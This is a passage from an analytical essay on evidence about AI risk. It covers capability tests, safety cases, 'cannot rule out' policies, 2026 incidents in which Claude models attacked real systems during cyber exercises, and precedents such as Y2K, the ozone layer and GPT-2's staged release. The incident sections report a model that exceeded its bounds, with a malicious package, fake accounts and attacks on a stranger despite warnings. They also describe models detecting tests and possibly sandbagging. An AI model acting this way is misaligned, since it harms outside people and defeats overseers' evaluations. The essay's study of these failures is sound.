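Test results also depend on how much computing power the model can use. According to a summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model did better the more tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) it could use on a task, up to 100 million and beyond. A tester who stops early will underestimate such a model. Sometimes the set-up limits a test unintentionally. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would attack outsiders. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs filled the model's working memory before the exercise ended. The researchers think it might have attacked more often in longer runs.

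A model can also become more capable after it passes. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks. Attackers can do some of this work themselves, as some did in the autumn of 2026 when they put older models into new harnesses.

Tests also differ from real use in ways that can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Success on the institute's undefended practice networks, where setting off an alarm carried no penalty, may overstate the danger to a real company. Scores on separate challenges can understate what a model achieves by combining skills, and developers under commercial pressure may prefer test tasks that their model does badly. The mismatch between a model's performance in tests and its behavior in use is called the evaluation gap.

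Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model might also underperform on purpose. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for 2024 models, but others thought it plausible for later ones.

### The inability case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear plants, railways and aircraft makers have long used them. The simplest one for AI is the inability case, which holds that a model is safe because it could not do serious harm even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list the premises it normally needs. In slightly simplified form, they are:

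1. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, has identified the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm.
2. The red team is about as good at finding such ways as real users, or the AI systems themselves, would be.
3. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot do the harm.
4. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on them.
5. That extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
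6. The model will remain incapable for as long as people use it, even if it learns or someone modifies it.

Only the fourth premise is a test result. The other five are judgments about the testers, the tasks and the future. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and they are independent, it can be only about 74% sure that all six are true. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as simply true, and they suggest attaching probabilities. If any premise is false, the developer no longer has an argument that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

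A safety margin makes the weaker premises less important. If the danger begins when novices with the model solve 40% of the challenges, the developer can set its threshold at 20%. An attacker with a better technique than the testers would then have to at least double a passing score to reach the dangerous level. Repeated testing guards against improvement over time. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment if a model's effective computing power had increased fourfold or if six months of improvements had accumulated. The margin has to be larger than any gain the model could make between two tests.

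All this makes a good argument when a model cannot solve even beginners' challenges. Littlewood and Strigini's problem with rare software failures is less severe here, because testers look for an ability that many kinds of harm would require and do not have to wait for the harm itself.

Proxy tasks cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch for new kinds of attack after release and take the model offline if they appear. They say this plan could fail if the harm comes too fast for anyone to respond, or if the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. They also noted in 2024 that earlier language models had not led to any new kinds of attack. For this part of the risk, then, even a careful inability case relies on the argument from no measured harm.

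### When models solve the tests

A developer can make an inability case only if the model fails the test. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, it is saturated, and the developer needs harder tasks. In the spring of 2026 the institute concluded that networks without defenses would no longer be enough to tell the most capable models apart. By December two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run, so nobody can argue that they are unable to break into an undefended network.

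The case for safety weakens well before a model reaches the danger threshold. If the threshold is 20% and the model scores 2%, it hardly matters whether the testers wrote good instructions. At 18%, a slightly better prompt or another hour of computing could push the score past the threshold, so the developer has to defend in detail every assumption about how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. Harder tasks also take longer to build, and a new model may arrive before they are ready.

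Goemans and colleagues describe two other arguments a developer can make. One is that existing safeguards prevent the harm (control), and the other is that the model would behave well even though it could do the harm (trustworthiness). Both require a different kind of evidence than a capability test provides.

### "Cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help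 a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as if it could. Other developers made similar decisions that year.

These decisions reversed the usual burden of proof, and Anthropic's policy required this reversal. The policy's threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the test was whether a model gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year was sensible because it avoids the weakness of Reflection's comparison with another recent model.

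The obvious objection is that "we cannot rule it out" could justify any safeguard. Nobody can rule out that a search engine or a chemistry textbook will help a terrorist, and no test can show that the probability is zero. If every possible danger called for safeguards, developers would never finish adding them.

This objection applies only partly to the decisions of 2025, because the companies had previously been able to rule out the same danger. An easy test can show that a weak model is safe even if it can't show that a strong one is dangerous. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models would help a novice build a weapon, that all 200 do well on a test of basic laboratory knowledge, and that half of the other 800 do well too. Any model that does badly is then harmless. A model that does well is one of 600, of which 200 are dangerous, so the probability that it is dangerous rises only from 20%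 to 33%. When a company's model starts doing well on such a test, the company loses its evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger. The laboratory trial with novices did not settle the question for models of that period either, because it could easily have missed a doubling.

But the phrase could mean a 3%, 33% or 90% chance, and these may call for very different responses. A company that relies on the phrase should also state what result would have let it rule out the danger. Otherwise it repeats the mistake of Earl Warren, who took the absence of sabotage as a sign that sabotage was coming.

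Company policies have since moved away from fixed thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic's original version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as the Centre for the Governance of AI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On February 24, Anthropic (2026) announced a substantially rewritten version. It had hoped that thresholds would be clear signals for the whole industry to act, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now lists "capability thresholds that would call for heightened mitigations" among its recommendations for the industry. The policy relies more on written risk reports, and in April Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee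 the company, to request outside reviews of them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy is designed above all for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable response to ambiguous tests, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell which result would oblige Anthropic to act. In an August 2026 statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training.

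### Exercises that reached real targets

The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 show how hard such evidence is to get. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where most programmers get Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

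Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real. At first Anthropic took that at face value and treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. It then showed pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away evidence that would have stopped it from finishing its task.

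Anthropic had audited its models' behavior before release and found no sign of anything this severe. None of the audits had included a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to solve within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Once Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, so the behavior was easy to detect for testers who knew what to look for. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke the models, and in every harmful run the model believed, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

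An inconclusive test result had also influenced which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on tests of behavior, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs and employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct. As in the octreotide trial, failing to find a clear difference was not good evidence that the two were equal.

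The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident in July. It had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, says that the attempts failed and that no harm is known to have resulted.

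Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute then replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Testers who only asked Mythos 5 questions would have concluded that it was much safer than it was.

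### What good behavior in a test can show

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether they would attack outsiders to solve a challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
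|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

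Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 carried out an attack in testing, but GPT-5.5's record is less reassuring. It mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so a similar but more capable model might carry it out. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was wrong or outside its task. For its 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the attack rate. The true limit is somewhat higher because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios and were not fully independent.

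Even that record is hard to interpret, because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behavioral test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so far more often, and in the replay of the July incident, Opus 5.5 seemed to hold back partly because it suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models have better values than Mythos 5 or are better at noticing when someone is checking.

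Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have been more careful on the real internet. But the incidents are a reason not to dismiss its 32% on those grounds, since Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when it attacked real people. In 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work, OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real.

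The problem was still growing in November 2026. Anthropic's investigators look inside a model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test and choosing its actions accordingly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that they found strong signs of this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. This awareness is harmless if Mythos 5.2 behaves equally well when it doesn't suspect a test. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare how the model behaves in situations it thinks are tests with how it behaves in similar situations it thinks are real.

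## Did precautions cause the quiet?

Counterfactual prevention means stopping harm that would otherwise have occurred. When a precaution succeeds, the harm that would have shown it was needed never happens. If engineers strengthen a dam and it never breaks, nobody can count the people who would have drowned, and a few years later the work may look like a waste of money.

Better detection does not solve this problem. Suppose a government takes a precaution against some danger from AI, and an observer who can detect any harm starts out thinking three possibilities equally likely. If the danger is imaginary, a year without harm is certain. If the danger is real and the precaution works, the chance of a year without harm is 95%. If the danger is real and the precaution is useless, the chance is only 10%. After a year without harm, Bayes' rule puts the probabilities of the three possibilities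 at about 49%, 46% and 5%. The observer can nearly rule out a useless precaution against a real danger, but the other two possibilities remain almost equally likely.

### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved computer storage by writing years with two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared power cuts, lost bank records and worse on January 1, 2000, but very little went wrong when the day came. By then the United States had spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, and worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion.

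*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the spending on the Y2K bug had been necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of it was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe ignored the bug, yet these countries had few failures. Small businesses in the United States also had few failures, though many had done little to prepare. Quiggin thought governments should have repaired the most critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only when they broke.

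Martyn Thomas defends the repairs in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, so he had a professional stake, but he also had evidence from tests. In 1998 the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers' clocks forward to January 1, 2000, and the reactor shut down. When Chrysler did the same at a car plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. If nobody had looked for these failures, they would have happened when the real date arrived.

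Thomas also disputes that Italy did almost nothing. By one estimate, Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Countries that started late also got corrected products from their suppliers and much better repair tools, which cut the price of fixing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. Quiggin replies that Australia should then have waited too. That is good advice for one country, but someone had to start early and pay for the tools.

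The quiet was also less complete than it looked. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries reported no incidents to the international center that tracked the bug, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In England, a hospital computer system miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The error was discovered only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

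Still, repairs cannot explain the whole gap between the forecasts and what happened. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The consultancy Gartner had also predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as systems began to handle later dates. Quiggin notes that nobody reported a failure of a critical system that year, and concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is slightly too confident, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, no failures in the first 35% leaves an upper limit of about six for the remaining 65%, though even six would have been far from the collapse that some people were storing food for.

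The Y2K repairs probably prevented serious trouble in some critical systems, but much of the money probably bought very little. Whether the bug was "real" doesn't settle how much of the spending was needed, since the first billion dollars of repairs can be essential even if the last billion is useless.

### The ozone layer

The claim that precautions prevented harm is much better supported for the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s scientists warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it. By the mid-1980s the damage over Antarctica was far worse than forecast (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*). Governments agreed to cut the chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

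*Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the treaty had worked. It used two climate models to simulate a world without the treaty, in which ozone-depleting chemicals kept increasing by 3% a year, and one of those models to simulate a world in which countries complied. Without the treaty, UV levels between the tropics and the polar regions would have risen by about 20% between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, and roughly quadrupled by 2100. Peak levels measured at clean-air sites stayed essentially constant for about 20 years.

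Nobody can observe the world without the treaty, so the 20% depends on models and on a guess about how much of the chemicals people would have kept using. Consumers or manufacturers might have abandoned some of them anyway, but McKenzie and colleagues chose a growth rate below the 3.7% to 4% of the years before the controls. The chemistry is well understood, and scientists can measure the chemicals in the air separately from the damage they do. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the recovery had the pattern that a fall in these chemicals should produce. MIT News describes the study as the first to show with high statistical confidence that the recovery is mainly due to that fall rather than to weather or greenhouse gases.

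The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty worked. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because of unusual winds around Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole, quotes an estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 peak. The weather could therefore have made the treaty look like a success in 2025 and a failure in 2026.

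### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It published a small version first, a medium one in May, a large one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the policy, explains that the staged release left time to study the risks and benefits of each size. In August OpenAI said malicious use of the large version could still change its plans.

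When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), but had seen no actual cases. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone, so someone could have misused the smaller versions without OpenAI finding out. Before the November release, there was no public use of the full model to study.

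Many people regard the episode as needless alarm. MIT Technology Review quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The precaution was also only partly effective, since several outside researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The best evidence for this view is that no serious harm from the model followed in the years after November 2019, when anyone could download the full version. OpenAI's caution cannot explain that. At most, the delay gave people nine months to prepare for a danger that turned out to be small.

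OpenAI's defenders can accept all this, because they argue that nobody knew in February 2019 how people would use the model, that a company can delay publishing a model but cannot undo it, and that the delay was short. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, also wanted to set a precedent. He said developers would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

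The defense of the decision is reasonable, but it does not show that caution prevented harm from GPT-2. Besides the nine-month wait, the cautious release of a harmless model made later warnings about AI easier to dismiss. Casado was still citing GPT-2 in 2024 as proof that such warnings are overblown.

### Elections and biological safeguards

By the 2024 US election, states had passed laws on deepfakes, and companies were removing covert political accounts. OpenAI said that in the month before the vote ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates. It is not clear that these efforts explain why no fake decided the election.

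Precautions probably explain little of the quiet. Someone whom ChatGPT refused could use an image generator on a private computer or Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which readily made pictures of the candidates from August 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI also suggests that filters made little difference, since a filter on an AI tool cannot stop someone who does not need the tool. The case that removing accounts helped is a little stronger. Most of the operations that OpenAI exposed had tiny audiences, but they might have grown if it had left them alone. The fake Iranian journalists, who went undisturbed for 15 months, placed nearly 100 articles, which was a real gain in reach but far from enough to decide an election.

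The Active Site laboratory trial was a more direct test for biological misuse. It found no significant gain for novices even with the models' usual filters off, so safeguards cannot explain the null result. The filters of 2025 therefore probably did not stop many novices who would otherwise have succeeded in the laboratory. They may have stopped a few trained people, whom the trial did not study, and they may matter more for later models. Real attacks are too rare to show whether either is true.

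### The charge of unfalsifiability

Anyone who predicts a harm that does not occur can say that the warning prevented it. Somebody almost always takes some precaution after a warning, so this excuse is almost always available. It lets forecasters claim they were right whether or not the harm occurs, which means their claim predicts nothing. People who accept the excuse have no way to learn that a precaution is useless and should end.

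Institutions have reasons to accept that precautions caused the quiet, whether or not they did. Quiggin points out that an official who called for full repairs before 2000 ran little risk, because he could always credit the repairs for a quiet January, while an official who called for restraint would have been blamed for any failure. Organizations also rarely conclude that their own work was unnecessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, in a report carried by USINFO (2000), wrote that there was no panic "because people believed correctly that the world was ready for Y2K".

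A skeptic who opposes every precaution can also explain away any outcome, by calling a precaution needless when it works and saying after a disaster that nobody could have known. Both those who think precautions prevented harm and those who think there was never any danger should say what they would have expected to see if they were wrong.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the best-known recent version of the charge in the AI debate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labor with AI, and open the essay by noting that their critics expect that work to destroy the world. The essay attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by current methods would develop alien goals and, once powerful enough, kill everyone.

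Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the AI systems that exist now. They agree that demanding a murderous superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior is weak evidence, since companies train models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but unreasonable to believe without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict how easy it would be to make today's models behave well, and have treated each new finding as compatible with what they always believed. If that is accurate, Yudkowsky has broken his own rule about expected evidence, which he used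 to criticize Earl Warren.

Some readers of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a sound logical argument is also evidence. One argued that certain dangerous behaviors would not appear until AI systems became very capable, so their absence today shows little. The same commenter complained that people dismiss such behavior as artificial when researchers produce it in an experiment. Another thought it did not matter whether an AI system's goals are alien, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous.

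The first reply is correct but incomplete. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will fall under a load it has never carried, but the engineer's theory has passed tests on other bridges. Barnett and colleagues are asking for similar tests of the theory that AI is dangerous. People who expect the danger to stay hidden until late should say which abilities a model would need before the danger appeared, and what they would conclude if a model acquired those abilities and still behaved well.

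Events since the essay have not settled the dispute. In 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during exercises, which is worse behavior than most users had seen. But Anthropic attributed the break-ins to reckless pursuit of a task, which is closer to the misbehavior Barnett and colleagues had called plausible than to a plan to kill everyone. Newer Claude models attacked much less often. This fits Barnett and colleagues' view that developers make AI safe by finding and fixing problems, but it also fits the worry that newer models are better at noticing tests.

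Barnett and colleagues themselves credit precautions with a safer outcome. They argue that language models became more controllable because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them. This claim of prevention is fairly good because people saw the problems before the patches and saw fewer of them afterward. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore defeats only claims of prevention that lack such a record.

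### Removing or varying the precaution

The most direct way to find out whether a precaution works is to see what happens without it. Open-weight models make this possible. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards with a little extra training. If open models cause more harm than guarded models of the same ability, the safeguards are probably preventing some harm, but if they don't, something other than the safeguards is probably keeping the guarded models harmless.

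GPT-2 after November 2019 is an early example, and it supports the view that there was little harm to prevent. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. Britain's NCSC found attackers using cheap open models. Safeguards may have driven them away from commercial models, or open models may just have cost less. The NCSC also found attackers using illegally resold access to commercial models, so safeguards did not keep everyone out. Comparing open models with closed ones has two general weaknesses. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so their record is weak evidence about the newest abilities, and private use isn't logged, so some harm will go uncounted.

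Comparing places with different rules, as Quiggin did with Italy and Australia, works the same way and has the same problem, because protection spreads from one place to another. Italian firms benefited from American repairs, and an AI company that adds a safeguard to satisfy one government often gives it to customers everywhere. A place without a rule may therefore look safe because of a rule elsewhere. For AI, a natural comparison is between American states that had deepfake laws in 2024 and those that didn't. Nobody found a decisive fake in either group, so the laws are unlikely to be the main reason for the absence. However, national platforms applied many of their own policies in all 50 states.

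Comparing periods avoids some of these differences but adds others, since models, users and attackers all change from one year to the next. Introducing a precaution in stages deals with both problems. Suppose a company adds a fraud filter in one country each month, in random order, and reports of fraud fall by 30% in each country just after the filter is added. A worldwide trend could not easily produce that pattern. The company would have to leave some users unprotected for a few months, which is easier to defend when nobody yet knows whether the filter works.

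Criminals may respond by opening accounts in a country without the filter, which would make it look more effective than it is. The method also works only for frequent harms. It could measure a filter's effect on fraud within months, but would be useless for a pandemic that might occur once in a century. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but the stages added abilities instead of safeguards, and everyone got each model size at once, so there was no comparison group. AI companies could run much better trials on ordinary misuse.

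### Blocked attempts and registered predictions

A company can also count the attempts its safeguards stop. A large count rebuts the claim that nobody wants to do what the safeguard forbids, but it does not show how much harm the safeguard prevented. Of the 250,000 image requests that ChatGPT refused, many were surely jokes, some came from the same people trying again, and anyone determined could go elsewhere. The count also leaves out every attempt that got through, and a filter that blocks innocent requests will produce a higher count than a precise one.

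The engineers who prepared for 2000 had a better method, which was to set a machine's clock forward and see whether it failed. Thomas describes how the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about 4% of those, or roughly three, had faults. That gives a count of prevented failures and a total to compare it with. An AI company could do something similar by taking a random sample of blocked requests, running them in a secure setting with the safeguard off, and asking experts how much the answers would have helped. This would measure what the model would have supplied, but not whether the person would have used it.

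The remaining check is to write predictions down beforehand. Someone who thinks a safeguard is preventing harm can state how much misuse to expect with and without it, by what date, and which result would show that it is unnecessary. This makes it much harder to claim afterward that the quiet was expected all along. Quiggin's doubts deserve more credit because he published them in September 1999, when being wrong would have embarrassed him. Gartner had also publicly forecast failures in 1999, but few people changed their plans when the forecast proved wrong.

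Advance predictions of what would happen without a safeguard can be tested only if some company, country or open model goes without it. The closest example of such predictions in AI is the set of forecasts for the Active Site trial, which compared novices with and without AI. A similar exercise could compare users with and without a safeguard, and ask the safeguard's supporters and critics to name the result that would change their minds.

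## How should the cost of being wrong set the standard of proof?

How much evidence a government should require before restricting an AI system depends on what it would lose by being wrong. It could restrict a harmless system (a false positive) or permit a harmful one (a false negative). People who oppose a law for lack of evidence mostly worry about false positives, while those who support it anyway mostly worry about false negatives.

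### The two errors

With the same evidence, a decision maker can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more real cases, and vice versa. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas notes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so that they miss as few real ones as possible, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

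How sure a decision maker has to be depends on how bad each possible error would be, so a low standard of proof can be as rational as a high one. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as testing a healthy patient, doctors should order the test whenever the chance of a heart attack is above about 1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than about 91% sure.

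In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He wrote that how strong it must be depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, quotes this argument and illustrates it with two factories. One tests a sample of polio vaccine, the other a sample of ball bearings for roller skates, and both samples are fine. Even if both batches are equally likely to be good, it can be reasonable to ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine.

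Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to decisions that scientists make long before they accept a hypothesis, such as where to set the threshold for statistical significance. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer, a stricter threshold reduces false positives, which lead to needless regulation and cost industry money, but it increases false negatives, which lead to weak regulation and harm public health. The same choice arises in AI research. With a threshold of 20% instead of the usual 5%, the Active Site trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success would have risen from about 36% to more than 60%, but false alarms would have been four times as common. A larger study can reduce both errors, but it costs more. Douglas cites a price of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study on 200 rats.

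Douglas's main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver three times. At the middle dose, Dow's scientists found tumors in 20 of 50 rats. In 1980 a pathologist for the US Environmental Protection Agency found them in 27. In 1990 seven pathologists, brought together at the paper industry's request, found them in nine, settling disagreements by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its rules on dioxin. In all three readings, rats at the two higher doses had significantly more tumors than untreated rats, so the dispute was over how dangerous dioxin was.

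Pathologists can honestly reach different results because some slides are borderline. One who counts every doubtful case as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who counts none. People who test language models have to make similar decisions about answers that are only partly useful to a criminal. If they tell an automated judge to pass all of these answers, they accept more false negatives, even if they don't mention it in their report.

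### Should scientists choose the threshold?

Jeffrey accepted that the costs of error matter but concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, because one finding can inform many decisions. For example, a doctor may want to give a vaccine to children and a veterinarian may want to give it to pet monkeys. Any single standard for declaring the vaccine safe will be wrong for at least one of them. A standard strict enough for children would stop the veterinarian from using a vaccine that is good enough for monkeys.

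Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and must have judged the evidence for that figure strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that the objection was among the most serious difficulties for his view.

Douglas adds that researchers who study causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, though nobody knows exactly how unreliable. The researchers can't put a precise figure on this uncertainty, so they have to decide whether the certificates are good enough to use. Katie Steele also concludes, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid such judgments in practice.

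Jeffrey's advice is still good wherever scientists can follow it. If researchers report only "no significant uplift", they have applied one standard of proof for every reader. If they give the estimated effect and its confidence interval, a company that wants a model to summarize invoices and a government that fears an epidemic can each apply their own. By Douglas's argument, researchers should also explain how they handled borderline cases, because readers can't correct for a choice they don't know about.

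### When a precaution pays

A simple formula shows how the costs of the two errors set the threshold for action. Let p be the probability that the harm will occur if nobody acts, L the loss if it does, r the share of that loss that a measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, society pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. The measure is worthwhile if the second total is smaller than the first, which is true when

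p × r × L > C

Dividing by rL gives the threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which the measure breaks even:

p = C / (rL)

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit, the possible loss is 1,000 units, and the measure would avert a fifth of that loss. It is then worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 1/(0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%, so someone who is 99% sure the harm will never happen should still support the measure. Jeffrey gives a much older example of this reasoning from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates argues that people should look for knowledge even though they can't be sure it is there to find. Jeffrey supposes, for amusement, that knowledge is worth about 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, which would make looking rational even if the chance of success were only about 1 in 1,000.

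The formula also shows why the argument from no measured harm can fail even when it is partly right. Suppose the initial estimate of harm is 20%. If a search that would detect 90% of harmful systems finds nothing, the estimate falls to 2.4%, still well above the 0.5% threshold. If the search would detect 99% of them, the estimate falls to 0.25%, and the measure is no longer worth taking.

But a low threshold depends on a cheap measure that works. The table shows what happens when the figures change.

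| Case | C | L | r | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| The measure averts much less | 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 5% |
| The cost includes lost benefits | 20 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 10% |
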